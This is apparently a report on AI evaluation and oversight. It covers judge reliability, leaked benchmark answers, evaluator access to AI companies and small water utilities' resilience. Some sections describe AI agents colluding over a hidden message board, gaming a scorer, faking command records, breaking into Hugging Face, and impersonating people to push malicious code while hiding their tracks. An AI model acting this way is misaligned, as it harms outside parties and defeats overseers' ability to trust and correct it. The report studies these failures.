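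*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) used a better design for three judges of narrower behaviours because it hid their verdicts from the human checker, but the human checked only ten audits per judge. One judge agreed with the human on seven of the ten, and the paper attributes the disagreements to the human misreading the scoring guide. That may be right, but it would also make one person's ratings an unreliable standard for evaluating judges.

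Different judge models also give the same transcripts different scores. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), agreement among three judges ranged from 0.63 for compliance with harmful requests to 0.75 for flattery on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers often want at least 0.8 before they draw firm conclusions. Some of the disagreement comes from individual judges being inconsistent. When Anthropic had one judge score the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85.

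A judge may also favour models from its own company. In Anthropic's trial, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as better behaved than other judges did, but its ratings of other companies' models were mostly similar to theirs. Averaging the scores of judges from several companies reduces this bias but doesn't correct a fault that all the judges share, so Anthropic advises users to read a representative sample of transcripts themselves.

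When a test finds no failures, the result is weaker evidence of a low failure rate if the judge misses some failures. If a judge flags none in 300 independent runs, the upper limit on the true failure rate is 1% for a judge that catches every failure and about 1.25% for one that catches only 80%.

### Leaked answers and faulty scoring

Public tests tend to become less reliable over time. The best-measured example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. It tests coding skill rather than safety, but OpenAI tracks coding skill under its framework for dangerous capabilities, so a wrong score could affect how it judges a model's risks.

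A model solves a SWE-bench Verified problem if its code passes tests that it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that the description did not include.

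The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems OpenAI audited. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set, and the 362 problems it did not audit may include more. If no fair attempt could solve any of the 82, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so the test had almost no room left to distinguish better models.

Models had also seen some of the answers, because the problems come from public code that AI developers use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

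GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. They account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, slightly more than the six points the best score had gained in the previous six months. Leaked answers may not explain all 31 solutions, but they could produce an apparent gain of that size. Because faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, a benchmark with both problems can still produce a plausible score.

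OpenAI competes on SWE-bench Verified and might gain from discrediting it. But OpenAI had produced the benchmark, as a corrected version of an earlier set, so it was criticising its own work. It published enough examples for outsiders to check the main claims.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers report results on SWE-bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified. It found leaks in SWE-bench Pro too, but they were rarer and less serious, and no model reproduced a complete solution word for word. However, in its February audit OpenAI counted faulty tests only in SWE-bench Verified, and a low rate of leaks is not evidence that a benchmark's scoring is sound.

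Testers can prevent leaks by keeping their questions private, as OpenAI does with some newer tests, but outsiders then cannot find faults like the 82 OpenAI reported. One compromise is to publish the method and a sample of questions, and keep the rest private but let an independent reviewer inspect them. Secrecy can also be necessary where a published test could help someone cause harm.

### Models that recognise a test

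A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic scenarios and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together these roughly halved how often Claude models said they were being tested. Several models also took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested, but their behaviour had not clearly improved. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and concluded that some models had overlooked the opportunity to misbehave because the new scenarios made it less obvious.

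A model might also recognise a test without saying so. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore showed each target model two transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. They then repeated the audits, but had the target model criticise the auditor's messages before they went into the conversation.

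| Target model | Chose the standard audit as more realistic | Chose the improved audit as more realistic | Score for concerning behaviour in improved audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Models can still easily recognise the improved audits in a direct comparison. But a model that can pick out the audit when asked to compare may not notice while it is being audited. The true rate of recognition probably lies between the rate at which models mention an audit unprompted and the rate in this comparison.

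GPT-5.5 scored lower partly because the scenarios were milder. In one standard audit, it monitored a power station, found that managers were hiding excess emissions, and sent an alert despite an order to stand down. The more realistic version began with the same instructions, but emissions stayed within the permit and nobody ordered GPT-5.5 to stand down, so it never faced the pressure that had led it to disobey in the first audit. It raised one alert, through the authorised channel.

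### The software around the model

The public usually uses AI models with instructions, tools and other software that companies have added, so a test that leaves these out may not measure what people use. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that audits models inside real coding products, including Claude Code and Codex CLI. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that a version of this add-on raised the share of audits that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose as more realistic from 9% to 21%. For Opus 4.8, the share rose only from 2% to 3%, so the right software alone does not make a test convincing.

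Technical faults can also be mistaken for a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's first Petri trial, two open-weight models reached through an outside service often failed to use their tools correctly. A model that cannot send an email may look safer than one that can, even though it refused nothing. In the original SWE-bench, some correct answers could fail because of the tester's operating system or Python version. Anyone comparing published scores therefore has to check that the testers used the same set-up.

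### Who uses the results

Popularity figures are weak evidence that these tools affect decisions. An older count by Ecosyste.ms lists 1,281 stars and 286 forks for Inspect on the code-hosting site GitHub. Starring a project takes one click, and a fork is a copy that someone makes in order to change the code. Download counts can mislead even more, because automated systems may download the same package many times a day. A listing in a catalogue of AI tools, such as the OECD's *Inspect*, helps people find the software but does not show that anyone acted on a result.

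There is better evidence that governments and large companies use the tools. The UK AI Security Institute says in *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* that it uses Inspect for many of its tests of frontier models. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and that the UK institute made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. These claims come from the tools' own makers, but they are fairly easy to check against published test reports. The institute is not a regulator and cannot block a model's release.

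None of these accounts describes a company delaying a release or adding a safeguard because of a result from Inspect or Petri, though companies may have internal records of such decisions. The clearest documented change is that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after its audit. That decision affected what the company tells the public about its models, but not which models it releases.

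The evidence mostly shows what these tools could let small organisations do. Anthropic's researchers used Petri to rebuild one experiment in about 15 minutes, after the original had taken more than an afternoon. However, they already knew what they wanted to test, and the early users Anthropic names were mainly research trainees and the UK AI Security Institute. The software is free, but a charity would have to pay for the models' answers and for staff to write questions and read transcripts.

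The charity could make sure its own test affects its decision by setting a limit before running it. For example, it could decide to reject any chatbot that might give a wrong deadline more than 2% of the time. It would then need about 150 correct answers in a row to independent questions before accepting one. A dated record of that rule, followed by a rejection, would be good evidence that the test had changed the decision.

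## What non-profit evaluators can do with access to companies

Charities cannot check most claims about catastrophic risk by testing a released chatbot, because the claims concern things like unreleased models, training records and how staff handle a warning. Checking them requires the company's permission, which independent evaluators including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce negotiate for.

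### What each level of access can settle

| What the outsider gets | A claim the outsider can check | A claim that stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | A released model rarely gives dangerous advice | An unreleased model is safe to use inside the company |
| An unreleased model and its written reasoning | The model does not cheat or deceive in the evaluator's tests | It behaves the same way in the company's own work |
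| Internal documents and written answers | The company's evidence supports its published conclusion | The documents leave nothing important out |
| Monitoring systems | A monitor catches attacks that the evaluator stages | Staff act on the alerts |
| Logs of training, tests and internal use | Agents did what the company says they did in an incident | The company handed over every relevant log |
| Staff and internal systems | The company follows its own safety procedures | Anything the company hides from its own risk staff |

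Access to a model before release lets an evaluator find problems while the company can still fix them. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, including pre-release versions. The results may not carry over to other settings, though. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure they do.

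An evaluator with access to a company's documents can test its argument as well as its model. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that covered the automation of AI research. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A review like this can show that a company's argument for safety is weak, but that does not prove the model is dangerous.

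Evaluators can get more direct evidence by attacking a company's monitors. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR and Redwood reported a similar result at OpenAI.

### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in was the first serious incident whose logs outsiders could examine in depth. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and methods. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood. On 29 July they agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which had added one of them. The company first offered them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice.

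OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had built, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their reasoning. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's systems themselves or put questions to the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents.

On the first two visits the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. An estimate from this set of how many agents took part in the attack would be too high. For the third visit OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for contact with the board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

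Three people could not read all this in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. They had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search and summarise the material, and checked what they could by hand. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. The broad counts are probably more reliable than the anecdotes, because the investigators could test the counts against a sample, while an AI agent had chosen and summarised many of the anecdotes.

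### What the investigators found

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from one another, but they discovered they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. One agent started the main message board on the evening of 8 July, and about 1,200 agents eventually used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

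Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes without breaking into anything. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject codes generated this way, so they looked for ways to fool it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked records of commands. All the fakes the investigators noticed were small trials, but more careful ones would have been harder to notice.

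On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. Early the next day it found a way to make the company's servers reveal unrelated data, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own code on them. About 700 agents joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had first said they were trying to steal the answers, as The Decoder reported in July. The motive affects the remedy, because these agents would still have had a reason to attack even if the answers had been locked up. Removing impossible tasks might have done more to prevent the attack.

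### What lay outside the agreement

The agreed questions covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases. That might explain much of what happened on the board, but the investigators had no mandate to follow it up.

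OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August, covering some of the same material. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company traced the behaviour back to May and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* notes that the security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings, but as an adviser to the company. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and had no mandate to confirm it.

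The evaluators themselves revealed the scale of the attack and the agents' reasoning, and gave a better account of the motive. Before they published, people thought one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

It is harder to show that the investigation changed conduct. OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run before the findings appeared. Amodei pledged in September to admit outside evaluators, less than three weeks after the findings, but Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in between was probably the more immediate cause. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Bonta counted the break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If the complaint relies on details that only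 the outside investigators published, that would be strong evidence that their work helped the state's case.

### Which contracts exist

On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Both companies then signed the White House accord of 29 September, which also calls for an outside auditor or evaluator but is not legally binding.

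Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the OpenAI and Apollo statements that Mowshowitz reproduces.

| Company and evaluator | Work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
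| Anthropic and METR | Six METR staff assess risks, incidents and practices, with access close to that of the company's risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic and Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Anthropic pays, and does other business with Accenture |
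| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people spend four months on whether models could secretly work against their developer | OpenAI can withhold material on grounds such as security or trade secrets |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks, from early December, on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and METR | Search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
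| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These arrangements are at different stages. Anthropic describes its partnerships as early, except the one with METR. OpenAI announced agreements with all four of its assessors, but wrote that it "intends" to conduct the work with METR and has only preliminarily agreed to a second METR project, which would test OpenAI's monitors.

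METR's access at Anthropic comes close to what Amodei promised. OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to HeadTopics, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages might show staff discussing a problem that no formal document mentions. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

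Companies have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator with wide access is a target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The risk of theft is a good reason to make evaluators work on company laptops in company offices, as METR does at Anthropic, but a poor reason for companies to choose which employees evaluators may talk to.

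### Who pays, who publishes and who can end it

METR and Transluce take no fee from the companies they assess, but they depend on those companies for computing power. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits in six days, and OpenAI also raised the limits on how fast they could use its models. If a company refused to provide either the credits or the higher limits, investigators would get through much less of the evidence, even if the company censored nothing.

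Anthropic expects evaluators to hold no shares in the developer and take no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Yet Anthropic will pay Faculty directly for its work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, a standard that Faculty's arrangement does not meet.

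An evaluator can have a conflict of interest even if the companies it assesses don't pay it. Apollo Research is building a product that monitors AI agents, and the companies it assesses could become customers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, though he thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks much like ordinary contracting.

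The terms differ more on publication than on money. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in defined categories. METR can dispute those redactions publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

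Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and it cannot publish anything about models that exist only inside the company. Most of the July attack came from such a model. If Wijk and colleagues had worked under Transluce's terms, they could have published findings on GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents, but little on the rest. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit, which can halt a release. That is useful if the committee acts on the findings, but if it ignores any that Transluce cannot publish, the public would not know.

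A company can also limit an assessment by ending it, which gives evaluators who hope to be invited back a reason to soften their criticism. Wijk and colleagues write that they expanded and revised their report substantially after each return visit. OpenAI could have ended their access after two days, leaving a thinner report based on transcripts that the company had selected. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

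Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily work may be similar, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can end the arrangement, because no law obliges it to keep METR.

Evaluators can disclose these limits. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. METR put a statement about redactions at the top of its Hugging Face report. In METR's early 2026 risk assessment of four companies, each company decided which of its secrets METR could reveal but had no editorial control.

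### Researchers without a contract

Most people who find a flaw in an AI model have no agreement with its developer. The developer's terms of use usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher who tests them may lose her account or receive a legal threat. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies not to sue over good-faith research that follows rules on privacy and disclosure (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend accounts for it (a technical safe harbour).

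A criminal could claim to be a researcher to gain protection. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted bodies such as universities vet applicants, or giving suspended researchers an independent appeal. Under either option, someone who used a flaw to harm people would not be protected, because the promise covers only research done in good faith.

Researchers who find a flaw also need somewhere to report it. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print parts of its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, as is customary in software security. That is enough when one company can fix the flaw, but the same trick may work on several companies' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting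 AI flaws, company programmes that accept reports of all kinds of flaw, and a centre to pass each report to every developer affected.

Companies have adopted parts of this. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting schemes for other companies, published a model safe harbour for AI research. Companies that sign up promise not to take legal action over good-faith research on their own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid researchers who got past certain safeguards, but these schemes cover few kinds of flaw and often admit only selected people. In October 2024 US officials refused to exempt AI safety research from a copyright law against breaking digital locks, partly because the main obstacles came from companies' control of their own platforms.

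Researchers and the public can also report harm to incident databases. The AI Incident Database is run by a non-profit, whose editors sort reports that come mainly from the news. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers news automatically. Test designers can search these databases for past failures, and legislators can use them to show that a problem has already occurred. They are a poor guide to how common incidents are, because they depend on what reaches the press and nobody records how often the same systems worked safely. When METR gained access to the major companies, it found dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across them. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log all such incidents and open the worst to independent investigators.

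### What audit laws could change

Voluntary access creates a selection problem because a company with something to hide can decline. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's assessment, but xAI, which received low marks in published scorecards, did not. Illinois's SB 315 limits that choice by requiring annual audits from 2028.

An annual audit could check whether a company followed its safety framework over the year, but it is less suited to investigating a fast-moving incident. The agents built their message board and broke into Hugging Face within about three days, and an auditor who arrived months later might find that the company had deleted the logs. Embedded evaluators could start work at once. Neither a yearly audit nor a voluntary contract guarantees that a company will keep its logs and admit investigators after a serious incident, so a legal duty to do both would help.

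California's register of AI auditors addresses a different weakness, which is that anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. With a register, the public can see who does this work and may have somewhere to complain about a bad audit, but a register cannot make a developer open its logs. Unless auditors must pass a test of competence and independence to register, registration may also lend authority to auditors who have neither. Critics made the same point about the federal register in Anthropic's draft bill.

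Even when the law requires a company to hire an auditor, the auditor still has an incentive to please the client. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has reason to avoid a dispute. Legislators could have a regulator assign the auditor, or limit how many years one firm may serve. They could also copy the best terms that evaluators have already negotiated, such as METR's right to publish without approval and to challenge redactions in public.

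The number of people needed is manageable. Apollo's six staff will spend four months at OpenAI, which amounts to two person-years of work. Assessments of that size at five developers would take ten people working for a year. However, Apollo is examining only one kind of danger, and the companies compete to hire the same specialists.

Illinois's audits may never begin. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would block them, while Trahan's revision would let them go ahead.

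## Keeping essential services running

Evaluators and auditors try to catch dangers before they leave the company. If they miss one, much depends on people who don't work in AI, such as the two or three employees who run a small town's waterworks.

### From a capability to its consequences

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. In one example, a criminal has a model write fake emails to a company's staff. The first harm occurs if an email gets him into the company's files. Wider damage follows if, for instance, he sells weapon designs from them to a hostile state.

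Companies' safeguards and most frontier AI laws act on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues concentrate on the other three, where a society can reduce harm without changing the model:

- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly. The company could hide its staff's contact details, and the state could punish offenders.
- Defence stops the use from causing the first harm. The company could train staff to recognise fake emails and let fewer of them open sensitive files.
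- Remedy limits the damage after the first harm. The company could keep false designs among the real ones to mislead a buyer.

Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep identifying new threats, choosing responses and checking whether they work. They doubt that controls on models will be enough, partly because training keeps getting cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Controls also block good uses, since a filter on virology stops students as well as terrorists. These are good reasons to prepare, but they don't show that any particular preparation works, and Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about the merits of their examples.

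In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues also call for stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development think tank. They also point to the limits of technical safeguards, especially for open-weight models. Those limits make resilience important, but only trials or real attacks can show whether a measure works.

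Resilience is also hard to measure. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes choosing measurable indicators for the capacities thought to help. For water supply, the share of utilities whose staff have practised running the pumps by hand would probably be a better indicator than the share with a written emergency plan.

### An attack on a town's water

Two attacks in 2026 show how an AI-assisted attack on a small town's water utility might unfold. In Mexico, an attacker used AI but never reached the equipment that controls the water. In Minnesota, attackers reached that equipment, but the published accounts do not mention AI.

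The Mexican utility serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how an unknown attacker got into its office network in January and had Anthropic's Claude explore it. Claude found a server that linked the office computers to industrial equipment and identified it as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in such equipment. Claude studied the manufacturer's documents, listed likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the control systems.

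The techniques were well known, but Dragos estimates that AI cut the time needed to build the attacker's tools from days or weeks to hours. It concludes that utilities need to monitor their industrial networks as well as restrict access to them. Dragos sells that kind of monitoring, and in this case the access restrictions kept the attacker out, though one failed attempt is too little evidence to show how often they would.

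Hackers attacked more than 30 water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, they disabled the controls and shut down the well and treatment plant, according to WTOP News' *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026). Investigators suspected Iran but had not confirmed its involvement when the first reports appeared.

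**Keeping attackers out.** TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* reports that the July attackers reached controllers without exploiting conventional software flaws, and identifies poorly secured internet connections as a weakness. In an earlier wave, from November 2023 to January 2024, attackers used default or missing passwords to compromise at least 75 controllers of another make. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, urges utilities to take their controllers off the public internet and to look for unrecorded mobile modems that contractors may have installed. State officials also recommend replacing default passwords, adding a second login step and separating control equipment from office computers, according to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*. Many utilities have yet to act, and on 17 November the security firm Securin found 791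 controllers of one model that the July attackers had targeted still online.

**Keeping water flowing.** Braham's water tower normally holds about two days' supply, and workers restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. Had the repair taken longer, residents could have made the supply last almost three days by using a quarter less water. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept their systems going by hand. Manual operation needs staff who know how to do it, and a town with two operators could not run its system this way around the clock for long. Neighbouring towns might be unable to lend staff if the attackers had hit them too.

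**Warning residents.** Local operators decide whether to ask residents to save water, and Braham asked its residents to do so for a few hours. Someone has to notice the problem first. Braham's workers saw that the well was malfunctioning before an automatic alert reached them, but an attacker who falsified the readings could hide a fault for longer, so it helps to check the tower in person too. If phones or the internet also failed, the town would need people to knock on doors. Many American communities have emergency response teams of volunteers trained in first aid and basic disaster work. These volunteers could knock on doors and carry water to people who cannot leave home, if the town already knew who those people were. The July attacks did not test this, because Braham's residents never lost their water supply.

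**Restoring service.** Braham's workers isolated the affected system, restored a backup copy and restarted the plant. The city then made sure the system had no connection to the public internet, since the same opening would have left it exposed to another attack. The backup has to be kept offline, or the attacker may damage it too. A town also needs spare parts, or a supplier who can deliver them quickly, because a broken pump would take much longer to replace than software.

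Stored water and manual operation worked in these towns. Minnesota counted more than 30 utilities as affected, but it included any system where investigators found malicious activity in its technology, even if the attackers had disrupted nothing. The count therefore doesn't show how many utilities withstood a serious attempt to cut off their water. It is also unclear whether the attackers tried to do lasting damage.

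### Volunteers for small utilities

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and more than 91% of them serve fewer than 10,000 people, according to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy. Few can afford security staff. In 2024 the Harris School, the hacker conference DEF CON and the National Rural Water Association started DEF CON Franklin, which sends volunteer experts to these systems.

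Cybersecurity Dive reports that by August 2026 the programme had sent 27 volunteers to 21 utilities in seven states and was still working with six of the utilities. Volunteers help staff to change default passwords, map their networks and write down what to do in an attack. Franklin's founder, Jake Braun, says almost none of the utilities had a written plan for an attack. In Wilder, Idaho, the superintendent of public works, Chelsie Johnson, made the improvements a volunteer suggested, then showed officials from neighbouring towns how to add a second login step.

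These accounts are good evidence that some utilities changed their practices. Finding out whether they suffered fewer or shorter attacks as a result would require a comparison with similar utilities that Franklin did not help.

Franklin has reached about one in 2,200 of the country's small systems. At its pace so far of roughly one utility a month, it would need more than 3,000 years to reach them all. Progress is slow because the utilities have too little time, and some dropped out to deal with lead pipes or chemical pollution. Operators can also be wary of strangers who offer free help, so the water association had to recruit the first seven utilities itself. Franklin does not lack volunteers. The Record's *DEF CON volunteers step up to help water sector* reports that 350 people signed up before Braun had to close the website.

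Franklin found that most security companies' free offers to utilities were useless in practice because they required an expensive device or a consultant to interpret the results. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* drew a similar lesson from a training pilot and recommended hands-on help. It also proposed making cybersecurity part of operators' licensing and continuing education. That would reach operators who never ask for a volunteer, though it would not pay for new equipment.

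Franklin is now trying to make better use of its volunteers. On 7 August it and the water association launched a monitoring service for small utilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026). Software monitors a utility's network, and the company that runs the software alerts the utility to any problem. The utility can then fix it or call a volunteer, Cybersecurity Dive reports. One expert can serve many more towns this way, because most will not need help at the same time unless there is a widespread attack like the one in July.

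University cybersecurity clinics can also help. Much like law clinics, they have supervised students advise local governments, non-profits and small businesses that could not pay a consultant. The organisation gets an assessment while the students gain experience, but a clinic that follows the academic calendar is poorly suited to emergencies outside term time. Because students move on, their written records matter almost as much as their advice.

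### Maintainers as defenders

Utilities, hospitals and banks depend on open-source software. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which changes go into it, so a maintainer who rejects a malicious change protects everyone who uses the program.

In July 2026 a maintainer of a real open-source project refused to approve malicious code that an AI agent tried to insert during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). This was the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report*, which describes 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press this maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier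 activity to look harmless. A member of the public who also suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, a rate of 21%, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 21% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because AISI tested Mythos 5 with its cyber filters off, and the public does not have access to that version. The runs were also not independent, since later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had misconfigured some tasks so that they seemed impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

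AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security team noticed traffic through the anonymity network Tor. Until then, the people the agent contacted had to protect themselves without warning. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

AI also makes that vigilance harder to sustain, because maintainers have to read a growing number of AI-generated bug reports. In a passage reproduced on longform.social, Anthropic describes a "deluge" of low-quality reports and says some maintainers asked the company to slow down its own reporting. Anthropic had little reason to invent a complaint about its own project, so the account is fairly credible. A false report can take as long to check as a true one. If a volunteer has five hours a week and each report takes half an hour, ten reports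 leave no time to fix anything or to look closely at code from a stranger.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic sends many of its reports through Project Glasswing. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair their software before other developers released similar models. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists the foundation itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks among the partners. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including some in water, power and health care, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Two years earlier, Bernardi and colleagues had recommended this general approach, in which companies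 release powerful models in stages and let defenders use them first.

Finding flaws proved much easier than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs, according to figures reproduced on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). Projects received nearly six reports each on average. If each flaw took eight hours to check and repair, a volunteer working five hours a week would need about nine weeks to fix one project's share.

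VulnCheck (2026), a security firm, later counted 26,153 findings. Maintainers had fixed 202, about 8% of the roughly 2,500 that Anthropic had sent them. The share of all findings fixed, 0.8%, understates their pace because Anthropic had not yet sent them most of the findings. Anthropic had withdrawn another 245.

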